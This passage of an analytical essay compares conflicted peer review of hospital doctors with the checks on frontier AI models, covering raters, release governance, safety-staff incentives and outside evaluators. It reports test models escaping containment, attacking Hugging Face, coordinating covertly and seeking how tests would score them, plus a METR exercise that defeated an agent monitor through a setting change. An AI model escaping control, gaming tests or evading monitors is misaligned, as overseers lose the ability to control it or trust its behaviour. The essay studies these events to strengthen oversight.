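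Two years later, one of the clinic's surgeons asked the hospital's medical staff to review Patrick's privileges, and the staff voted to recommend ending them. The partner who had made the 1979 complaint chaired the hearing. Patrick asked the panel members to testify about any personal bias against him, and they refused. He resigned before they reached a decision.

A jury found that the clinic's partners had specifically intended to harm competition. It awarded Patrick $650,000, which the trial court tripled to $1.95 million under antitrust law. An appeals court called the partners' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional" but held them immune because Oregon supervised peer review. The Supreme Court disagreed because no state official had the power to overturn a hospital's decision about a doctor's privileges.

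The verdict did not establish that Patrick was a good surgeon. Leaving a patient unattended is a legitimate reason for a review, and a rival can make a correct complaint for a bad reason. But nobody could trust this panel to judge whether a complaint was correct.

The 1986 Act came too late to protect the Astoria doctors, because it covers only reviews that began after Congress passed it. It requires that a hearing officer or panel appointed by the hospital not be in direct economic competition with the doctor. That would probably have excluded the clinic's surgeons, but it still allows reviewers who profit from the doctor's work. California's broader rule bars panel members who would benefit financially from the outcome.

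Both rules apply when a hospital proposes to discipline a doctor and the doctor asks for a hearing. They protect doctors from unfair punishment, but they do little for patients when a hospital decides not to act against a profitable doctor. Redding held no hearing on its heart programme, so there was no panel whose interests anyone could challenge.

### How rarely hospitals report a doctor

By the end of 2007, 2,845 of the 5,823 American hospitals on the register, or 49%, had never reported a doctor. Before the register opened, the government had expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year and the American Medical Association had expected 10,000, but the average was 650.

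A hospital could be among the 49% without having covered up for a bad doctor. The 11,221 reports averaged only about two per hospital over 17 years. If each report had been equally likely to come from any hospital, about 15% of hospitals would have filed none by chance. Small hospitals have fewer doctors to report, which explains some of the gap between 15% and 49%. In South Dakota, 75% of hospitals had never reported anyone, compared with 24% in New Hampshire.

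However, there is other evidence of reluctance. In a survey that Levine and Wolfe cite, 96% of doctors agreed that they should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who had encountered one had not done so. Another study found that hospitals in states with strong penalties for failing to report were 40% more likely to have reported a doctor over five years than similar hospitals in states with none. The states may differ in other ways, but differences in how common bad doctors are seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

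Reports do not always lead to action either. Of the 9,877 doctors whom hospitals had reported by September 2008, 952 faced no later action against their licence despite having two or more reports, including one doctor who had nine.

### How often reviewers agree

Peer review also depends on reviewers being able to recognise poor care. Researchers often test this by giving several doctors the same cases and calculating kappa, a measure of how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

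kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the invented example below, two reviewers judge 1,000 cases, and each finds fault with 200.

| | Second reviewer finds fault | Second reviewer finds none |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds fault | 85 | 115 |
| First reviewer finds none | 115 | 685 |

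The two reviewers agree on 770 of the 1,000 cases, or 77%. If each picked 200 cases at random, they would agree on about 68%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only (0.77 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.28. The second reviewer faults fewer than half of the cases that the first one faults.

Doctors who review their colleagues' cases can agree poorly with one another. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* describes a study in which 30 doctors rated 319 cases. Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.28. For pairs of reviewers, the median kappa was 0.26, with a range from −0.07, slightly worse than chance, to 0.62. Neither years of practice nor earlier experience of peer review significantly affected the ratings.

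Some kinds of review are more reliable. *Potential value of patient record review to assess and improve patient safety*, which surveys studies of general practice, found kappas of 0.63 and 0.83 in the only two that reported one. But *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, on peer review of medical assessments of people's ability to work, reports a reliability of 0.39 on its main criterion, although the reviewers had a manual. Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.7 as good.

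These figures measure disagreement, not favouritism, and a committee that discusses a case may do better than one doctor reading alone. But low agreement makes it easier for an interested party to get the answer it wants. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding fault with an operation, independently of the others. A hospital that consults three of them has a 94% chance of finding at least one who clears the surgeon, and a 78% chance of finding at least one who doesn't. It can then rely on whichever opinion suits it, whether it wants to keep a surgeon or remove a rival.

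### The case for insiders

Hospital doctors have advantages in reviewing their colleagues. A cardiologist can read an angiogram, and a colleague in the same hospital may know that a surgeon has recently become careless or accepts patients other surgeons turn away. Safety staff at AI developers have a similar advantage over outside reviewers.

Evidence from state medical boards supports the argument from expertise. In New York, 31% of reports from hospitals and other facilities led to misconduct charges or the surrender of a licence, whereas in many states fewer than 10% of consumer complaints lead to discipline. Hospitals seem to be right fairly often when they do report. Some boards, however, said this is because hospitals fear lawsuits from doctors and so report only when the evidence is strong. In content moderation terms, their reports have high precision but probably miss many cases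 (low recall).

The argument for confidentiality is that doctors will criticise a colleague more honestly if their words cannot end up in court or in a newspaper. This is plausible, especially in a small hospital where the critic will soon need the colleague's help. Confidentiality also lets doctors admit their own mistakes. In *Patrick*, the clinic's partners made a related argument about legal liability, and the Court said they should address it to Congress.

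The register's figures do not show that legal protection produced more discipline. Hospitals filed 830 reports in 1991 and 532 in 2006, though they might have filed even fewer without immunity. At Redding, doctors did speak candidly to four chief executives in a row, but they needed someone with the power to act and no share in the profits.

A regulator could also see peer review records that are kept from the public. Levine and Wolfe recommend giving the agency that runs the register the power to demand these records. The regulator could then recheck a sample of cases without publishing what any doctor said about another.

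### Who commissions an outside review

Many hospitals also voluntarily send cases to outside experts. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes a Californian appeal, decided in July 2026, involving a cancer surgeon at Sequoia Hospital. Several hospital committees had reviewed her cases over several years and obtained a review from an outside expert who did not work with her. The committees concluded that she was exceptionally skilled but repeatedly showed poor judgment.

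At another Tenet hospital, in Modesto, an independent review found that 13 of 23 bypass operations were medically unnecessary, and the insurer Blue Cross cancelled its contract, North Coast Journal reported. Insurers, and the medical directors who review claims for them, have the opposite interest from hospitals.

But an outside review usually begins only when the hospital asks for one. Redding's managers could have commissioned a review at any time after 1995, but Tenet hired consultants only after the FBI raid, according to California Healthline's *Tenet Hires Independent Medical Auditor, Sends Investigators to Redding Medical Center*. A hospital that commissions a review can also choose the expert and the cases, and may be able to keep an unwelcome result private.

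The 2008 study for California's medical board proposed taking that choice away. According to extracts in the Alliance for Patient Safety's *Lumetra report recommends our "Black Box" concept*, hospitals would still screen their doctors' work, but would send every case that failed the screening to an independent organisation chosen by the board or a legislative committee. Urgent reviews would take no more than three days. The hospital could still reject the recommendation, but could not conceal it, because the medical board would get a copy. A hospital could, however, set its screening so loosely that few cases failed, though checks on a random sample of the cases that passed would reveal this.

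Cost does not explain Redding's refusals, though it is a reasonable objection to requiring outside review everywhere. As a very rough guide, an outside review of a denied insurance claim in California costs $726. Even at ten times that price, reviewing 100 of Redding's heart cases would have cost $726,000, less than 1% of what the hospital earned for Tenet in a year. A small rural hospital would find that much harder to afford, yet its only qualified reviewers may be the surgeon's partners or competitors.

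## People inside AI companies who check the company's own models

AI developers leave most of the checking of their models to their own staff and contract workers. Contract raters grade a model's answers, engineers review the code it writes, and safety staff test whether a new model is dangerous before executives decide what to do with it. The raters earn an hourly wage from an outside contractor and are timed as they work. Engineers and safety staff are paid much more and often own shares in the AI company.

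### Fifteen minutes for 500 words

Google pays contractors such as GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to supply raters who grade and correct its AI's answers. A rater approves an answer by giving it a good mark. Google doesn't publish the number of raters, but The Nation (2025) reports an estimate of up to 12,000 at seven to ten contractors.

According to Guardian reporting reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), one rater who joined GlobalLogic in early 2024 initially had 30 minutes per task, but six months later had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes. If an answer makes ten factual claims, that leaves about 80 seconds to check each one, down from nearly three minutes.

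Other raters had even less time. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* describes a woman who did dozens of tasks a day at roughly ten minutes each. Bloomberg had earlier found that people grading Bard, Google's first chatbot, sometimes had only three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

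Ten raters told the Guardian that they were disillusioned, partly because of the deadlines, and felt they were putting out an unsafe product. One had to rush work on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. A rater of Google's search results wrote in Fortune (2024) that a few minutes per result was "less time than it takes to do the job right".

These are workers' own accounts, some from people in a dispute over pay, and they don't show how many more errors got through when the time limits were shortened. GlobalLogic could find out by having specialists regrade a sample of answers from before and after the change. The patent evidence gives some reason to expect a difference. Exposing an invented fact takes a search, which a rushed worker can skip by approving the answer, so time pressure probably favours approval here too.

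Raters also sometimes lack the expertise to judge an answer. Google's contractors used to let them skip questions that required knowledge they lacked, such as advanced mathematics or coding. According to Android Authority, later instructions required them to grade the answers to such questions anyway.

Google disputes how much the ratings matter, saying in a statement in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* that they help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is right, a rushed rating can make a bad system look good to the people deciding whether to release it.

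The raters are also poorly placed to object. Futurism puts their pay at $16 to $21 an hour. More specialised "super raters" first earned $28 to $32, but GlobalLogic later hired others through third parties at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. A team leader told Fortune (2025) that the company restricted staff's use of its internal "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. Bitter (2026) reported similar complaints, of chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals, in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*.

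### Reviewing 45 times as much code

Engineers at AI developers increasingly review code instead of writing it. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies.

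Those figures measure output, not how carefully anyone reads it. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer wrote 100 lines a day and a colleague spent 20 minutes reviewing them. At 45 times the volume and the same pace, reviewing one engineer's daily output would take 15 hours. Reviewers must therefore read faster, skip some of the code or leave some to software.

Volume also matters, even if the quality of review stays the same. If reviewers missed 30% of errors in 2024, and there is now 45 times as much code with as many errors per line, they would have to miss less than 0.7% to let through no more errors than before. Claude may well make fewer errors per line than people did, and automated tests catch many of the rest. Some of the extra code is probably in tests and temporary tools, where a mistake does little harm. But together these would have to offset the 45-fold increase to keep the number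 of harmful errors from rising.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the data needed to tell whether review has become worse, such as the review time per thousand lines or the share of errors that reviewers miss.

The developers have a reason to catch bugs because they run the code themselves, like the lender that keeps its loans on its own books. A bug that crashes a training run costs the company money within hours, but there is less commercial pressure to find a bug in the software that monitors a model, because that bug may cost the company nothing until the model harms somebody outside it.

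An incident at OpenAI provides some evidence of what insiders can miss, though it concerns model behaviour rather than code review. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the attack.

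OpenAI has responded partly by using software for more of its monitoring. It now monitors its models in most uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI still decides how sensitive the monitors are and what happens after an alert.

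### Who can stop a release

Developers generally assess the most serious risks in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. First, internal teams test whether the model has a dangerous ability, such as substantially helping someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum says outside assessments can complement this internal work but not replace it.

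The table shows how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided the decisions in 2025. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Internal safety teams | Internal safety teams |
| Review the results | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior member of staff |
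| Decide | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Overrule the decision | Board of directors, including its Safety and Security Committee | Board of directors |

Everyone in the first three rows works for the company, and the chief executive, who has the main say, is also responsible for its revenue.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the nearest thing to an independent veto at either company. Its members are directors, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee doesn't test models and relies largely on what staff and executives tell it, so it can do little about a danger that the testers missed or didn't report.

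Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence. Its trustees own no shares in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust to eventually choose a majority of the board. The trust does not sign off on releases. It could replace directors who ignored a warning, but that would probably take longer than a launch. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

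OpenAI's board learned in November 2023 how hard it can be to use its formal powers. It dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in a dispute that was not about any particular release. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

A veto over releases can also come too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before the public had access to the models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over this kind of risk in November 2026. The attorney general's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

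OpenAI now wants the checks to start earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. These are sensible places to check, though OpenAI still conducts the reviews itself.

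### The people who do the testing

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks. In July 2024, the company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work without announcing it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also left the role.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised its preparedness team. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had disbanded the team days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, but senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company's head of safety and its ethics lead had also recently left.

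There is a reasonable case for splitting up a central risk team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that such a team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Testers who work beside the engineers may notice more and get problems fixed sooner. But they may also end up reporting to a manager who has a launch date to meet, which would give them more reason to keep quiet.

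Staff can still reach conclusions that the company would rather avoid. In September 2026, OpenAI classified its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that the rating requires stronger safeguards.

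Testers also need enough time. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newer models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That claim is plausible for standard tests, which software can run overnight, but less convincing for open-ended work, in which a tester may find something odd and need another week to understand it.

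### What shares do to a reviewer's judgment

Staff at AI developers commonly receive part of their pay in shares, which they earn over several years. The financial stakes are unusually high now because OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion.

Suppose a safety researcher owns $1 million in company shares and will receive another $1 million in shares only if she stays. If she recommends a delay that lowers the company's value by 2%, she loses $40,000 on paper. If the company dismisses her, she loses the $1 million she has not yet received, which is 25 times as much.

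Owning shares can also give staff a reason to be cautious. A disaster that halved the company's value would cost this researcher $1 million. If the delay made such a disaster 4 percentage points less likely, it would save her $40,000 on average, enough to offset what the delay costs her. But this counts only harm that lowers the company's value. If most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on hospitals and banks, and the developer never pays for it, the shareholders lose little.

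A fixed bonus for launching a model would be a cruder incentive than shares, similar to the profit-related pay of the managers at Redding. Shares work more slowly but affect almost everyone at the company, so a worried researcher may struggle to find a colleague, manager or executive who does not also gain from the launch. This is one reason it matters that Anthropic's trustees own none of its shares.

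### The pauses of 2026

Despite these incentives, both companies held back their most advanced work in 2026.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Experimental models had exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and reached outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause became public on 25 or 26 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It was the company's second halt in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

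On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety-related projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before going ahead.

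Six weeks is a significant delay in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also delayed its first version of Claude, by about six months, because it was unsure how safe the model was.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm what a developer has given up. A commenter on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. The transfer of 100 staff makes it less likely that the pause was only for show, though only Anthropic knows what it would otherwise have done.

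### Did staff restrain the company, or did leaders choose to wait?

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for ways to slow the development of the most advanced models. Around the same time, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about where the technology was heading, which drew lawmakers' attention. Three former OpenAI employees wrote in a letter that one of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for this kind of slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

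By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was using the term himself and linking to the employees' letter. He said he had changed his mind because of how fast AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He doesn't credit the letter with persuading him, but staff pressure seems likely to have helped.

Skilled researchers also have leverage that GlobalLogic's raters lack, because they are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rival companies became more interested in the practice when they heard this. Caution can therefore help a developer recruit, at least while the people it wants to hire care about it.

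Employees asked for a slowdown, but executives decided whether and when to have one. Amodei writes that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, but doesn't explain who proposed it or whether anyone could have insisted on it. OpenAI paused after an incident, while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. Neither company has published anything that shows a safety team stopping a training run against the chief executive's wishes.

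The pauses are therefore good evidence that these leaders will accept some delay, which many sceptics doubted. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen under a leader who refused. Redding's doctors also took their concerns to the hospital's chief executives, but four in a row were unwilling to act.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety employees

Around the time its September pause ended, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Both had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

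Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak wrote that the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much with outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had needed the access for recruiting and said she later asked the IT department to remove it.

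OpenAI said that all three employees had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the employees' recommendations, which included continued access for outside evaluators.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. A developer with valuable secrets needs rules to protect them, and safety staff can break those rules like anyone else. But the company has not published the specific violations, so colleagues can't tell which conduct was forbidden. If those colleagues then tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow, the dismissals will have weakened reporting even if each one was justified. The three former employees say that people still at OpenAI are already afraid to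 speak.

In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT, according to a summary by KFGO. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over his dismissal, which he claims came after he repeatedly raised concerns about the chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

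### What staff may say

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise that they would never criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth more than everything else they owned. After the news site Vox revealed these terms in May that year, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises.

The change did not end confidentiality agreements. A few weeks later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that these agreements still kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A former employee may now call OpenAI reckless, but could still be sued for publishing the internal document that would prove it. OpenAI said the dismissals of October 2026 were also about confidential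 information.

Developers also have less dramatic ways of controlling much of what the public learns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over which risk research it could publish. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this concession.

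### Who California's whistleblower law protects

SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe, and report, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

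SB 53 protects employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. This goes further than California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

The law's main weakness is its narrow eligibility. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most safety researchers. An engineer who reviews Claude's code for an ordinary product might not qualify, and a GlobalLogic rater almost certainly would not, because she doesn't work for the developer.

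The law also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not included, so SB 53 may not have protected what Korbak told METR, even if his account of his dismissal is entirely correct.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Extending the law's protection to every employee, and to what employees tell an evaluator the company has invited in, would be an easy improvement.

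Such a change would also make it easier to check a voluntary pause. The engineers who run the computers are the people most likely to know whether Anthropic postponed its training run, and many of them may not have safety duties. If the company had lied about the pause, they could probably rely on California's general whistleblower law to report it to the state as a suspected violation of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had kept its word but started again in January before its security was ready, they might have a danger to report but no violation. In that case, SB 53 would protect only those whose job includes safety.

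## Outside evaluators of frontier models

AI developers also invite checks from third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or examine the developer's safety practices. The developer cannot dismiss the evaluator's staff, but it can usually decide whether to invite them, which model they see, how long they have and, in some cases, what they may publish.

In a typical evaluation, the developer lets the evaluator send questions and tasks to a nearly finished model over the internet. The evaluator tests whether the model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer then summarises the results in a system card, a document it publishes with the new model, and decides for itself whether to release the model. A good result does not certify that the model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government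 body that tests frontier models, explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science of evaluation was too young to support such a certification.

### Who runs the evaluations and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators tend to appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of their funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

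The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some financial ties. A simple count also gives a quick automated test the same weight as weeks of expert work. A shared funder does not prove that an evaluator was lenient. To test for leniency, researchers would need evaluators with different funders to assess the same model, much as the forensic experts scored identical files for opposing sides.

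### What evaluators need from developers

METR, a nonprofit in the United States, relies on donations. It takes no payment from developers for assessments, but it accepts free credits for running their models. The British government funds AISI. Although neither organisation depends on developers' fees, both need a developer's consent to test a model before its release.

That consent can come with a tight deadline. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AISI's early guidance allowed one to two weeks for its lightest, mostly automated tests, including quality checks and a written report. Its most thorough tests could take several weeks. An evaluator with less than a week can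 therefore look for obvious warning signs but has little time to follow them up.

With "black-box" access, an evaluator sees only the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access shows some of the model's internal calculations, and "white-box" access lets the evaluator examine all of them and retrain the model. An evaluator with more access is less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but a careless or dishonest one could also leak more.

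Apollo has gained deeper access by doing research with a developer. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. Outsiders rarely see these versions. Joint research can reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss, but it also gives the evaluator a relationship with the developer to protect.

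Free credits can create a similar dependence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish grants, which an evaluator controls while the funding lasts, from credits, which the provider may be able to withdraw. They studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access those tests relied on were at most partly independent.

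An evaluator's staff may also have a personal stake in the result. A developer's former employee may still own its shares, and would then face the same conflict as the safety researcher whose savings depend on a launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would be harder, because few other people have the necessary skills.

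### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025, evaluators proposed minimum conditions for their own work in a standard called AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the standard has four main conditions:

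- **Technical access:** the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- **Computing power:** there is enough to repeat tests and explore unexpected results.
- **Time:** the evaluator has long enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Analytic autonomy:** the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

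The fourth condition does the most to protect independence. Without it, a developer could give an evaluator a powerful model, plenty of computing power and a month of access, but still withhold the one system that worries the developer's own staff.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" technical access without specifying when an evaluator needs each kind of access. A developer can therefore argue that five days of black-box access is sufficient. AEF-1 also lets the developer choose its evaluator, a power that the Gujarat reform took away from polluting plants.

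The Forum has since set further conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. These evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Testing a model over the internet reveals little about how its developer uses it. A developer may let thousands of AI agents write code and run experiments on its own computers, with other software monitoring them for misbehaviour. An evaluator needs to observe that arrangement in operation to check it.

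An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

The exercise uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one in which a small change to a setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it.

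In that case all four steps of the check worked. But METR's public report describes no procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to fix a problem. The assessment was also a one-off, with only tentative plans for another. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that developers may commission such reviews mainly when they expect good news. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since Anthropic let METR attack a safety system and METR found weaknesses in it, but a company with more to hide could choose not to invite evaluators at all.

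METR used the results in a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. The companies did not require METR to get their approval before publishing.

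### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about the data and then to give them more of it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how an automated test would score them.

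OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 in free credits from the company. To check whether OpenAI had left out much of the relevant material, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent behind each one in their transcripts. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

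But they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and placed off limits to its own researchers too. They also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask the company for it. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them added at the company's request. These did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

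The investigators did not have time to read all the material themselves. A person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and many transcripts ran to several million. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Automation bias can therefore affect outside evaluators too.

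### Who decided what the public could read

OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

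That statement helps readers tell a harmless cut from one that hides a finding. The Frontier Risk Report is less helpful here. The companies could not veto the report, but METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

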